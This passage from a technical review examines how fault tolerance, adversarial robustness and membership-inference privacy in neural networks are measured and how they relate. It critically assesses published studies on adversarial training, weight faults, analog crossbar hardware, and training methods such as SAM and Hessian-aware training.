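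Dangarikar and Merkel attribute the large spread to the pattern of faulty weights. However, each run started training from different random weights, so some of the five networks may have been more fragile. Testing many fault patterns on each of several networks would separate these causes. The runs also added new faults to the old ones at each step, so one damaging fault early in a run can lower the rest of its curve. Neighbouring points are therefore not independent evidence.

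### Average and worst case

Even a precise average can be misleading, because it doesn't show how much the drop in output varies. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare two simple networks whose inputs are all 1. One outputs the average of $n$ inputs and the other copies a single input, so both output 1. If each input fails with probability $p$ and then reads zero, both outputs drop by $p$ on average, but the variance of the drop is about $p/n$ for the averaging network and about $p$ for the copying one.

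With 1,000 inputs and a failure probability of 1%, the averaging network almost always outputs between 0.98 and 1. The copying network outputs exactly 1 in 99% of cases and 0 in the rest, and this difference between the networks would matter to a car maker.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define fault tolerance by the chance of a large loss. A network is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-fault-tolerant if

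$$P(\Delta \ge \varepsilon) \le \delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase in the network's loss caused by faults. The probability covers both the random faults and the choice of input. If the faults are permanent, it describes a large number of chips, each with its own damage. If they come and go, it can describe one chip over time.

Calculating the average error exactly would mean considering every possible set of faults. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that even approximating it to a fixed accuracy is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works for all networks is unlikely to exist. They derive an approximation for networks with wide layers, rare crashes and neighbouring neurons that do similar things. The approximation assumes that the network responds smoothly to small changes, and they note that it can fail for ReLU.

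Sampling avoids these assumptions but can miss rare but severe failures. If 300 random fault patterns all prove harmless, the experimenter can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of patterns are harmful. That is reassuring about ordinary wear, but not about an attacker who searches for the harmful patterns.

To estimate the worst case, researchers search for harmful faults. Carter and colleagues set the largest weights to zero first, because losing a large weight changes the answer most. Stutz and colleagues use a more general search, in which an attacker can flip a limited number of bits, at most one per weight. The search repeatedly calculates how each weight affects the loss, changes the weights to raise the loss, and keeps only the largest changes that the limit allows.

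Such a search can prove that a network is fragile, but not that it is tolerant, because a better search might find worse faults. Stutz and colleagues describe a defence that stored each weight in a single bit. It seemed to withstand one bit-flip attack, but other researchers broke it with a version designed to produce a particular wrong answer. Mathematical bounds can prove that a network is tolerant, but a network without such a proof isn't necessarily fragile.

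### The generalization gap

Duddu, Rao and Balas proposed the generalization gap as a practical substitute for fault injection. They reasoned that a network that overfits, or fits peculiarities of its training data, comes to depend heavily on a few weights, and that losing those weights would do great damage. A network that generalizes well would depend on its weights more evenly, so the remaining weights could make up for the loss. As evidence, they compared networks trained with and without a penalty on large weights.

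Earlier work gives some theoretical support. Bernier, Ortega and colleagues (1999), in *An Accurate Measure for Multilayer Perceptron Tolerance to Weight Deviations*, introduced a quantity called mean square sensitivity, which predicts how much a network's squared error grows when its weights change. The principle is easiest to see if every weight $w_i$ is off by a small, independent random amount with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For an output $y$ and a correct answer $t$, the expected squared error becomes roughly

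$$(y-t)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

Each derivative measures how much the output changes per unit change in one weight, so the sum is small when the output responds weakly to every weight.

Noise in the inputs has a similar effect, with derivatives for the inputs in place of those for the weights. The two kinds of derivative are related. Suppose the weight $w_{ij}$ connects input $x_j$ to a neuron in the first layer whose sum is $s_i$. Then

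$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_{ij}} = x_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i w_{ij}\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_i}$$

Both contain $\partial y/\partial s_i$, the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's sum, so shrinking the weights in later layers tends to reduce both, as in the bound of Tsai and colleagues. A new input often resembles a training input with some noise added, so low sensitivity to noise may also help the network generalize.

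*A Quantitative Study of Fault Tolerance, Noise Immunity, and Generalization Ability* (Bernier, Lopera and colleagues, 2001) derives measures of all three properties for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers. It concludes that these formulas justify the relation between fault tolerance and generalization that others had reported. Experiments in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalization and Learning Trajectory* (Murray and Edwards, 1992) also suggest this relation. Adding random noise to the weights during training improved both fault tolerance and generalization on two classification problems.

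These results show that some training methods improve both properties, but they don't show that measuring one can replace measuring the other.

The gap depends only on the answers a network gives, so it does not reflect changes in fault tolerance that leave those answers the same. For example, the split network in the previous section has the same gap as the original. *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks*, a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, found that such differences in reliability can be significant.

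Ordinary training produces such differences too. Bernier, Ortega and colleagues (2000), in *Obtaining Fault Tolerant Multilayer Perceptrons Using an Explicit Regularization*, point out that networks trained with different settings or starting weights can perform similarly but differ in how well they tolerate weight errors. To address this, they added a term to the training procedure that directly reduces sensitivity to weight errors.

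A small gap can also indicate a bad network. A network that guesses at random has almost no gap, because it does equally badly on training and test data.

The gap is also subject to sampling error. Duddu, Pillai and colleagues trained a network to tell two groups of points apart and found that a little random noise in the inputs reduced the gap from 24.3 to 22.9 percentage points. They concluded that small amounts of noise improve fault tolerance. But all the test accuracies they report for this task are multiples of 1/70, which suggests that the test set had only 70 examples and that the improvement came from one extra correct answer.

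### The spread of the weights

Duddu, Rao and Balas also measured the standard deviation of the weights, which was 0.048 in the network trained with the penalty and 0.452 in the other. They interpret a low standard deviation as a sign that all neurons matter about equally, so the network can tolerate losing any one of them.

But the standard deviation also depends on the scale of the weights. Rescaling the two-neuron network from the previous section raises the standard deviation of its eight weights from 0.83 to 4.3 but does not change the effect of stuck-at-zero faults, the kind that Duddu, Rao and Balas studied.

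Stutz and colleagues limited every weight to a narrow range during training. This made the bit errors larger relative to the weights, yet the network tolerated them better. The network had to use more of its small weights to give confident answers, so each one mattered less. This supports the idea that spreading computation across more weights improves fault tolerance, but the benefit did not come from the smaller scale of the weights.

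Spreading a network's computation over more weights helps against only some faults. Carter and colleagues varied the number of weights their network summed for each output from 4 to 16. Using more weights reduced the error when weights were stuck at zero, but increased it when weights were stuck at a very large value, because each faulty weight affected a wider range of inputs.

### Flatness

Flatness is how little the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. It is closer to fault injection than the gap is, because measuring it involves changing the weights. But it only covers small changes. A network can be flat around its current weights and still fail when a flipped sign bit moves one weight by half its range.

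Rescaling also affects flatness. If a network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and should output 1 for an input of 1, its squared loss is $(ab-1)^2$. The loss is zero wherever $ab = 1$, and its greatest curvature there is $2(a^2+b^2)$. This is 4 if both weights are 1, but about 200 if $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 0.1. The second network seems 50 times as sharp, although it computes the same function.

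As in the earlier rescaling example, the difference is real for noise of a fixed absolute size and an artefact for stuck-at-zero faults.

The loss and the outputs can also react differently to noise in the activations. *Synaptic balancing*, a study of learning rules for noisy biological networks, describes two networks that behave identically without noise but differently when noise reaches their hidden neurons. It measures this sensitivity by how much the noise interferes with the computation, which tests without noise cannot reveal.

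### Information under attack

Galloway and colleagues, who treat adversarial examples as faults in the input, proposed to measure how much a network's answer still reveals about the correct label as an attack gets stronger. If $Y$ is the correct label and $T$ the network's answer, the information is

$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid T)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before we see the network's answer, and $H(Y\mid T)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a network calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, its accuracy is zero, but anyone who knows about the mix-up can work out the right label from its answer. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, each answer carries one bit of information about the label.

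Galloway and colleagues applied the measure to networks that read house numbers, for which the maximum is about 3.2 bits. In one attack, they altered the images so that each digit would pass for the next one, 0 for 1, 1 for 2, and so on. As the changes grew, accuracy fell to zero. The information fell at first, then rose to its maximum, because the network was consistently answering with the next digit. They argue that by this point the images had become pictures of that digit, so the answers were correct.

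That may be a fair way to judge large changes to an image, but it would be a poor way to judge hardware faults. If a fault swaps two of a network's outputs, the information stays the same, even though the network gets every example of those two classes wrong.

Galloway and colleagues treat a gradual loss of information as a sign of robustness. Under the attack described above, the network trained with a penalty on large weights fell from about 2.50 bits to roughly 2.0 before recovering, while the one trained without it fell from about 2.75 bits to roughly the same level. The first network's smaller loss, about 0.50 bits compared with 0.75, reflects its lower starting point rather than a better result under attack.

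Carter and colleagues object to calling noisy inputs "faults" because the term normally refers to damage to the system itself in fault-tolerant computing. Whatever the term, information under an input attack does not measure how well a network copes with damaged weights.

### Measuring adversarial robustness

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after an attack of stated strength has altered them. It depends on the attack as well as the network. Dangarikar and Merkel's unpruned, fault-free network had an accuracy of 94.06% under an attack that altered the image in one step, and 91.17% under one that took up to 40 smaller steps within the same limit. Accuracy under the worst possible attack within that limit could be lower still.

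Attacks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Most use the gradient of the loss, which shows the direction in which to change each pixel. In one of Galloway and colleagues' networks, the gradients vanished before the attack reached full strength. An attacker using another method might have gone further.

Robust accuracy is easiest to interpret next to ordinary accuracy. A network with a robust accuracy of 60% may have been 95% accurate without the attack, or only 62%.

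### Measuring resistance to membership inference

To test a network's privacy, a researcher gives an attacker some records from the training data, called members, and some others, called non-members. The attacker gives each record a score for how likely it is to be a member, and guesses "member" if the score is above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly accuses. There are four common ways to summarize the result:

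- **Attack accuracy** is the share of correct guesses. With equal numbers of members and non-members, guessing at random gives 50%.
- **Membership advantage** is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. With equal numbers, it is twice the amount by which attack accuracy exceeds 50%.
- **The area under the ROC curve**, or AUC, covers every threshold at once. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no better than chance.
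- **The true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives** is the share of members that the attacker can identify while wrongly accusing only one non-member in a thousand.

The last of these can reveal a serious leak that the others hide. Suppose there are 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. In network A, 200 members stand out clearly, while the other 9,800 look just like non-members. In network B, every member scores very slightly higher than it would have as a non-member. (The figures for B assume that the scores follow a bell curve.)

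| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack accuracy | 51% | 51% |
| Membership advantage | 2 points | 2 points |
| AUC | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 2.1% | 0.12% |
| Members among the records flagged at that threshold | 210 of 220 | 12 of 22 |

An attacker who flags only the highest scores will be right 95% of the time in network A, but barely more than half the time in network B. Network A gives the 200 people who stand out almost no privacy, even though both networks look almost perfectly private by the first three measures.

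Low false-positive rates are hard to measure with only 1,000 non-members, because a rate of 0.1% is then a single record. Even when the rate is low, most of the records an attacker flags may be non-members. If non-members outnumbered members by 100 to 1, the attacker would flag about 1,000 non-members along with the 210 members of network A, and only 17% of the flagged records would be members.

*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) found that privacy risk varies widely between records. It therefore proposed a privacy risk score, which estimates the probability that a particular record was in the training data.

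They also showed how much a weak attack can understate the risk. Earlier researchers had tested two defences by training neural networks to carry out the attack, and reported accuracies close to 50%. Song and Mittal tested the same defences with simpler attacks, which compare measures such as the model's confidence with a separate threshold for each class. Attack accuracy against one of the defences, MemGuard, rose from 50.1% to 69.1% on one dataset and from 50.3% to 74.2% on another. MemGuard adds noise to the model's outputs to confuse an attacking neural network, but the simpler attacks could still exploit the information left in those outputs.

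The table summarizes what each measure involves and where it can mislead.

| Measure | What changes in the test | Average or worst case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under random faults | weights or activations | average | rare but disastrous faults; damage confined to a few inputs |
| Accuracy under deliberately chosen faults | weights or activations | worst case found | worse faults that the search overlooked |
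| Generalization gap | the data, from training to test | average | redundancy; every fault that the intact network's answers do not reveal |
| Standard deviation of the weights | nothing | neither | the difference between scale and importance |
| Mean square sensitivity | weights, by small random amounts | average | large faults |
| Flatness | weights, by small amounts | either, depending on the definition | large faults; the effect of rescaling |
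| Information under attack | inputs | worst case found | consistent mistakes; hardware faults |
| Robust accuracy | inputs | worst case found | stronger attacks; hardware faults |
| Attack accuracy, membership advantage and AUC | whether a record was in the training data | average over records | a few highly exposed people; stronger attacks |
| True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | whether a record was in the training data | the most exposed records | slight leaks about everyone else; stronger attacks |

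## Does training against adversarial examples make a network less tolerant of faults?

Adversarial training probably makes a network less tolerant of faults, although nobody has measured the size of the effect well. Three studies have compared adversarially trained networks with networks trained only on unaltered images by damaging both. In all three, the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy. But the networks were small, and in two of the studies the two groups also differed in other ways. The claim goes back to Duddu and colleagues, whose evidence is mostly indirect.

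### TRADES and the generalization gap

Duddu and colleagues made their networks robust with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that treats accuracy and stability as separate goals. A network can fail on an altered image in two ways. It may already have the original wrong, or it may have the original right and change its answer after the alteration. TRADES has a term for each:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\ell\big(F_\theta(x),y\big)+\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon_{adv}} d_{KL}\big(F_\theta(x),F_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

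The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is the largest difference an attacker can cause between the network's probabilities for the original image and for the altered one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $d_{KL}$. Suppose the network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 for the original. Changing these to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.23, while swapping them gives 1.76. The second term does not use the label, so it penalizes any change of answer, even from a wrong one to the right one.

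In the main experiment, Duddu and colleagues trained a network with nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. As a baseline, they also trained a network with Tikhonov regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss, typically for large weights.

| Training method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
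| Plain | 95.50 | 86.24 | 9.26 |
| Tikhonov | 89.19 | 82.24 | 6.95 |
| TRADES, bound 2/255 | 90.12 | 81.93 | 8.19 |
| TRADES, bound 4/255 | 91.02 | 80.05 | 10.97 |
| TRADES, bound 8/255 | 93.26 | 76.04 | 17.22 |

They take a larger gap to mean lower fault tolerance. Adversarial training with a bound of 2/255 produces a smaller gap than plain training does. By this imperfect measure, mild adversarial training makes a network more fault tolerant, and only the stronger versions make it less so.

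The pattern almost disappears on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. In a fully connected network, the gap was 8.83 points with TRADES and 8.60 with plain training. In a convolutional network, it was 8.86 and 8.01. Duddu and colleagues call the TRADES gaps significantly higher, but the 0.23-point difference in the fully connected network is within the sampling error of a test set of 10,000 images. In the convolutional network, TRADES gave slightly better test accuracy than plain training (90.73% against 90.59%), so its gap was larger only because it fitted the training images more closely.

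### The wrong baseline

Duddu and colleagues also injected faults. When they raised the share of parameters stuck at zero from 50% to 90%, the TRADES network lost 26.93 points of accuracy and the Tikhonov network lost 1.14. The comparison did not include a plainly trained network, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

They had a reason for choosing this baseline. In theory, adding a little random noise to the inputs during training has the same effect as Tikhonov regularization. They wanted to know whether adversarial noise does too, and it evidently does not. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, show why the two kinds of training differ in the simplest case, a classifier that draws one straight boundary between two classes. ("Weight decay" is a penalty on large weights.)

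Let $m$ be a training point's distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the point is on the wrong side, and let $\lVert w\rVert$ be the overall size of the weights. The loss on the point is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\lVert w\rVert m}\big)$$

An attacker who can move the point by $\varepsilon$ will push it straight towards the boundary, so adversarial training replaces the distance $m$ with $m-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a point 2 units inside its class counts as 1.5 units inside, and a point 0.3 units inside counts as 0.2 units on the wrong side. Weight decay leaves the distances unchanged and adds $\lambda\lVert w\rVert$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours smaller weights, which make the loss change more gradually with distance, so points far from the boundary keep some influence over where it lies.

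A network trained with a weight penalty can't replace a plainly trained one as a baseline, especially in a test of faults. In the earlier study by Duddu, Rao and Balas, such a penalty raised accuracy under faults by about 30 points without any adversarial training, which is as large as the difference between the TRADES and Tikhonov networks. The architectures and fault rates differ, so we can't subtract one result from the other, but the missing penalty alone could have produced the whole difference.

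The same problem affects another of their comparisons. The standard deviation of the weights was 0.125 in the TRADES network and 0.032 in the Tikhonov network on CIFAR-10, and 0.179 and 0.024 on FashionMNIST. The Tikhonov penalty is supposed to shrink large weights, so these numbers are weak evidence of what adversarial training did.

### Comparisons with plain training

Tsai and colleagues did include a network with standard training. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and networks with four fully connected layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons. During adversarial training, each pixel could change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

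They then attacked the images and the weights together. At each of 100 steps, the attack calculated how the loss depended on every pixel and every weight, then changed each one slightly in the direction that raised the loss. The total change to each pixel had one limit, and the total change to each weight had another. By varying these limits, Tsai and colleagues could measure how accuracy fell under different combinations of input and weight changes. The adversarially trained network withstood altered inputs, but it was less accurate than the standard network when the weights changed.

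This is a worst-case result about many small, coordinated weight changes, which an attacker might manage but ordinary wear would not. A difference in the size of the two networks' weights could also explain the result more simply, without any other effect of adversarial training. The standard network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) with settings that the adversarially trained one did not share, and such differences can easily leave weights of different sizes. The limit on weight changes was the same absolute amount for both networks, which can put a layer with smaller weights at a disadvantage, as the rescaling example showed. Expressing the limit as a share of each layer's typical weight would have tested this explanation.

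Dangarikar and Merkel avoid the problem of scale because their faults set weights to zero. Their network had three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters, and also classified MNIST digits. Plain training lasted ten epochs. For the adversarially trained version, they added five epochs in which half of the loss came from unaltered images and half from adversarial images whose pixels could change by up to 0.3. They then set an increasing share of the weights to zero, up to 80%, and repeated the whole experiment five times.

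The adversarially trained networks began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates, and the two average curves differed noticeably after 20%. This result deserves more weight than the generalization gaps because it comes from the direct test with the most realistic faults. Still, two other causes could explain it.

One is the extra training, since five more epochs on unaltered images might also have changed how the network relied on its weights. It is hard to guess whether they would have made it more or less fragile, but a control group trained on unaltered images for those five epochs would have shown this.

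The difference could also be due to chance. With 40% of the weights at zero, the adversarially trained networks' average accuracy has a standard error of about 14 points. Even if the plainly trained networks had lost no accuracy, their lead would have been about 28 points, or two standard errors. With five runs, a lead must be almost 40 points to be significant in a conventional t-test. The difference may well be real, since the curves kept the same order over a range of fault rates, but the points along a curve are not independent.

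Dangarikar and Merkel's pruned networks were more accurate than the unpruned one when faults held 40% of the remaining weights at zero, although they had expected pruning to make the networks more fragile because each remaining weight should matter more. Average accuracy was 70.41% without pruning, 80.89% after pruning 20% of the weights, 93.60% after 40%, 89.10% after 60% and 72.36% after 80%. With 80% faults, all the networks were close to guessing.

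This is less surprising than it seems, because removing small weights that contribute little hardly changes the damage from a given *percentage* of faults. Suppose that only 20 of a network's 100 weights matter and that pruning removes the other 80. Losing a random 40% of the weights then destroys about eight important ones, with or without pruning. The result therefore does little to explain why adversarially trained networks might be fragile.

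### Larger networks on analog hardware

The broadest comparison comes from Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*. A crossbar is a grid of wires with a tiny programmable resistor at each crossing. The resistors store the weights, and voltages on the rows represent the inputs. The current through each resistor is the voltage multiplied by the stored weight, and the currents in a column add up, so the chip computes a neuron's whole weighted sum in one step. (NVM, or non-volatile memory, keeps its contents without power.)

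The wires and surrounding circuits have their own resistance, which makes nearly every sum slightly wrong even though no single weight fails. Tao and colleagues simulated two such crossbars and found that the output deviated from the correct value by an average of 14% with 32 rows and columns, and 26% with 64.

They tested residual networks, which have skip connections. The networks had 10 layers for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and each came in a narrow version and one four times as wide. For each of these four designs, they trained one network normally and four adversarially, with bounds of 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 255.

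On unaltered images, the plainly trained networks lost an average of 3.4 points of accuracy when moved to the smaller crossbar, and the adversarially trained ones lost 6.2. On the larger crossbar, the average losses were 6.4 and 10.3 points. The largest loss was 20.12 points, in an adversarially trained network, while no plainly trained network lost more than 9.83. The table shows some results for the narrow networks on the larger crossbar.

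| Network and task | Training | Accurate digital chip (%) | Analog crossbar (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers, CIFAR-10 | plain | 89.85 | 86.51 | 3.34 |
| 10 layers, CIFAR-10 | adversarial, 2/255 | 84.55 | 75.98 | 8.57 |
| 10 layers, CIFAR-10 | adversarial, 6/255 | 75.22 | 69.27 | 5.95 |
| 20 layers, CIFAR-100 | plain | 67.44 | 57.92 | 9.52 |
| 20 layers, CIFAR-100 | adversarial, 2/255 | 59.81 | 45.55 | 14.26 |
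| 20 layers, CIFAR-100 | adversarial, 6/255 | 49.00 | 33.33 | 15.67 |

The adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy even though they started with less. The result is also less likely to be specific to one network or dataset. However, stronger adversarial training did not always lead to a larger loss of accuracy, since the 10-layer network lost more with a bound of 2/255 than with 6/255. The errors also came from a simulation of one kind of chip, and they affect almost every sum systematically. A network that loses a lot of accuracy from them might still tolerate a few dead neurons well.

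### When faulty hardware helps

In the same experiments, Tao and colleagues found that hardware errors often raised accuracy on adversarial images, mostly when the attack was stronger than the one used in training. Under an attack of 8/255, the 10-layer network trained with a bound of 2/255 was 16.20% accurate on a digital chip and 27.79% accurate on the larger crossbar. Under an attack of 2/255, the crossbar lowered the same network's accuracy from 69.42% to 66.26%.

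The attacker in these tests knew the network's weights but not the hardware, and so designed the images for a digital chip. The crossbar computes a slightly different function, so some of the images no longer fool the network, but its errors also cause other mistakes. The net effect is lower accuracy under weak attacks and usually higher accuracy under strong ones. One exception was the 20-layer network trained with a bound of 6/255, which was slightly less accurate on the larger crossbar than on a digital chip under an attack of 8/255 (18.21% compared with 20.12%).

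Random noise reproduced only part of the benefit. When Tao and colleagues ran the networks digitally and added noise with the same average and spread as the crossbar's errors, the gain peaked at 4.85 points, compared with 11.59 on the crossbar.

Adversarially trained networks still lost more accuracy on ordinary images, so these results don't show that they tolerate the errors well. The protection also might not survive a better-informed attacker. Tao and colleagues cite earlier tests on plainly trained networks in which much of it disappeared once the attacker could use the hardware to design the images. But the errors can change which training bound an engineer should choose. On a digital chip, the 20-layer networks trained with bounds of 2/255 and 6/255 were about equally accurate under an attack of 2/255 (42.52% and 41.39%). On the larger crossbar, training with the 2/255 bound was clearly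 better, at 37.06% against 29.46%.

### Why might robust networks be more fragile?

Duddu and colleagues blame overfitting, and adversarially trained networks can certainly overfit. In *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (Yamada, Kanai and colleagues, 2021), the gap between training and test accuracy for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 grew from 5.11 points with plain training to 21.95 with adversarial training at a bound of 16/255. But the second figure, unlike the first, measures accuracy on attacked images, and a network can overfit the attacks it trains on without overfitting ordinary images.

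A network can be fragile even when the gap between its training and test accuracy on ordinary images is small. Dangarikar and Merkel's digit networks had a test accuracy of 98.35%, so their gap was at most 1.65 points, but they lost an average of 28 points of accuracy with 40% of their weights at zero.

If adversarial training concentrates a network's computation in fewer weights, random faults are more likely to do serious harm. The best illustration is a linear classifier that Galloway and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Adversarial training with an attack bound of 0.25 first shrank most of the weights towards zero, then made large changes to the few that remained. The resulting classifier was 96% accurate on ordinary images and 71% accurate under the attack it had trained for. The same attack reduced a classifier trained without adversarial examples to 1% accuracy.

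But the adversarially trained classifier was easy to break in another way. Galloway and colleagues made it no better than guessing by switching on about 20 of the 784 pixels, those with the largest positive and negative weights. They compare the attack to dead pixels in a camera. The plainly trained classifier withstood it. The result is also relevant to faults in weights, because each pixel in a linear classifier has exactly one weight, so a classifier that depends on few pixels depends on few weights. It is still unknown whether adversarially trained deep networks also depend on few weights, and the weight spreads that Duddu and colleagues measured are not enough to tell.

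Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples, and that faults push it back. Their data fit this explanation. The stronger of their two attacks lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points without faults, depending on how much they had pruned the network, and by 10 to 18 points with 40% faults.

That explains why a damaged network is easier to attack, but not why it makes more mistakes on ordinary images. A boundary far from the examples should help prevent those mistakes. If all cats lie at −1 on a line and all dogs at +1, plain training may leave the boundary anywhere between them, say at 0.7. Training against changes of up to 0.8 forces it to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. If a fault then moves the boundary 0.5 to the right, the robust classifier loses some robustness but still classifies every unaltered example correctly. The plain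 classifier's boundary moves to 1.2, so it misclassifies every dog as a cat.

For the robust network to do worse on ordinary images, the same faults must move its boundary much further. Yamada and colleagues offer a reason to expect this: adversarial training makes the loss sharper, so that it rises faster when the weights change. They prove it for a linear classifier. The attacker can raise the exponent in the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$, the permitted change times the size of the weights. If a fault adds a small amount $t$ at right angles to the weights, their size grows by about $t^2/(2\lVert w\rVert)$, so the attacker gains a little more. At the minimum that the proof considers, the curvature of the loss in these directions is

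$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\lVert w\rVert}$$

so doubling the bound doubles the sharpness for weights of a given size.

The proof covers an unusual case where the attacker can move every training example exactly onto the boundary. More importantly, all the curvature comes from the attacker's term. That term is missing on unaltered inputs, so the same classifier's loss is completely flat in those directions. The theorem therefore explains why faults would damage robustness, but gives no reason to expect them to cause mistakes on ordinary images.

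Yamada and colleagues measured the loss on adversarial images, so their experiments have a similar limitation. They found that the loss of their 18-layer networks grew sharper as the training bound increased, on both CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. They scaled the weight changes to the size of each filter, so rescaling does not explain the result.

Tao and colleagues calculated how strongly each layer responds to ordinary images compared with random errors. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and 4 produces a sum of 5 from the input (0.6, 0.8), which lines up with the weights, but only 3 from the equally large input (1, 0). Random errors in the inputs disturb both sums by the same amount on average, so they matter more when the sum is 3. Adversarial training weakened the response to images, relative to random errors, in the later layers of the 10-layer networks. These calculations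 used intact networks on a digital chip, so they are independent of the accuracy losses they might explain.

Some of the differences were tiny, however. A related measure for the last two convolutional layers of a 20-layer network averaged 0.1325 after plain training and 0.1304 after adversarial training. That corresponds to about 3% more noise, which could not by itself explain accuracy losses that were more than 50% larger.

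Of the three explanations, sensitivity to errors in the later layers has the most direct support, because researchers observed it in the same networks that lost more accuracy. It also suggests a remedy, penalizing that sensitivity during training. When Tsai and colleagues added such a penalty to adversarial training, the overall score for accuracy under joint attacks on inputs and weights rose by about 24%.

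## Does training for tolerance of weight faults help against adversarial examples?

Training a network to tolerate weight faults probably does little by itself to protect it against adversarial examples. It seems to help more when combined with adversarial training. The effect depends heavily on which faults the network has learned to tolerate. A method that handles one kind of fault, such as small changes to every weight, can fail on another, such as random bit flips or bit flips chosen by an attacker.

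### Noise and dropout

The simplest approach is to damage the network a little at every training step. *Dropout* sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step, so the network learns not to depend on any particular neuron. This resembles the stuck-at-zero fault model, except that different neurons fail each time. Another option is to add a small random number to every weight before calculating the loss, as Murray and Edwards did in 1992.

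If the noise $n$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and is independent for each weight, the average loss is roughly

$$E[L(w+n)] \approx L(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}$$

The noise raises a weight as often as it lowers it, so the effects of the loss's slope cancel out on average and only those of its curvature remain. Training with weight noise therefore favours flat regions, where the loss changes little if the weights move.

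### Sharpness-aware and Hessian-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, considers the worst nearby weights instead of the average ones:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho} L(w+v)$$

Each SAM training step calculates the gradient, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and calculates the gradient again there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. For example, if the first gradient is (6, 8), its length is 10, so with $\rho = 0.05$ SAM moves the two weights by 0.03 and 0.04, which raises the loss by about 0.5. SAM therefore roughly minimizes the loss plus $\rho$ times the length of the gradient.

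Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, penalize the curvature directly. The Hessian is the table of all the second derivatives of the loss, and its trace is the sum along the diagonal, the same sum that appears in the formula for weight noise. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so they estimate the trace using random vectors $v$ whose entries are +1 or −1:

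$$\mathrm{Tr}(H) = E[v^\top H v]$$

In the two-weight network from the section on measurement, with loss $(ab-1)^2$ and both weights equal to 1, all four entries of the Hessian $H$ are 2. The product $v^\top Hv$ is 8 for $v = (1, 1)$ and 0 for $v = (1, -1)$, and the average of these values, 4, is the trace. Hessian-aware training adds a multiple of this estimate of the trace to the loss, but only when the curvature exceeds a threshold that is updated during training. Training was unstable without that condition.

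To test the method, Pranto and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with 21,840 weights and flipped its bits one at a time. After normal training, 48.27% of the weights had at least one bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. The share was 48.63% after SAM and 38.83% after Hessian-aware training.

They conclude that existing ways of reducing sharpness do not protect against bit flips. Their evidence is weak, because SAM did not make their digit networks flatter. The average trace was 134 with SAM, compared with 124 after normal training and 87 after Hessian-aware training. SAM also lowered accuracy from 98.73% to 97.15%, which suggests that its settings did not suit the task.

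Still, there is good reason to doubt that flatness is enough, because the Hessian describes the effect of small weight changes, while a flip in the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number can multiply a weight by 10³⁸. Hessian-aware training must therefore help in some less direct way. Pranto and colleagues found most of the improvement in the fully connected layers near the output, but this does not explain why those layers coped better with such large changes.

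### Clipping and random bit errors

Stutz and colleagues wanted to save energy by running a chip's memory at a lower voltage, which makes some of its bits unreliable. Their simplest training method, weight clipping, moves any weight outside a fixed range back to the nearest limit after each update. Clipping helps the network tolerate bit errors even though it makes them larger relative to the weights, as the section on measurement explained.

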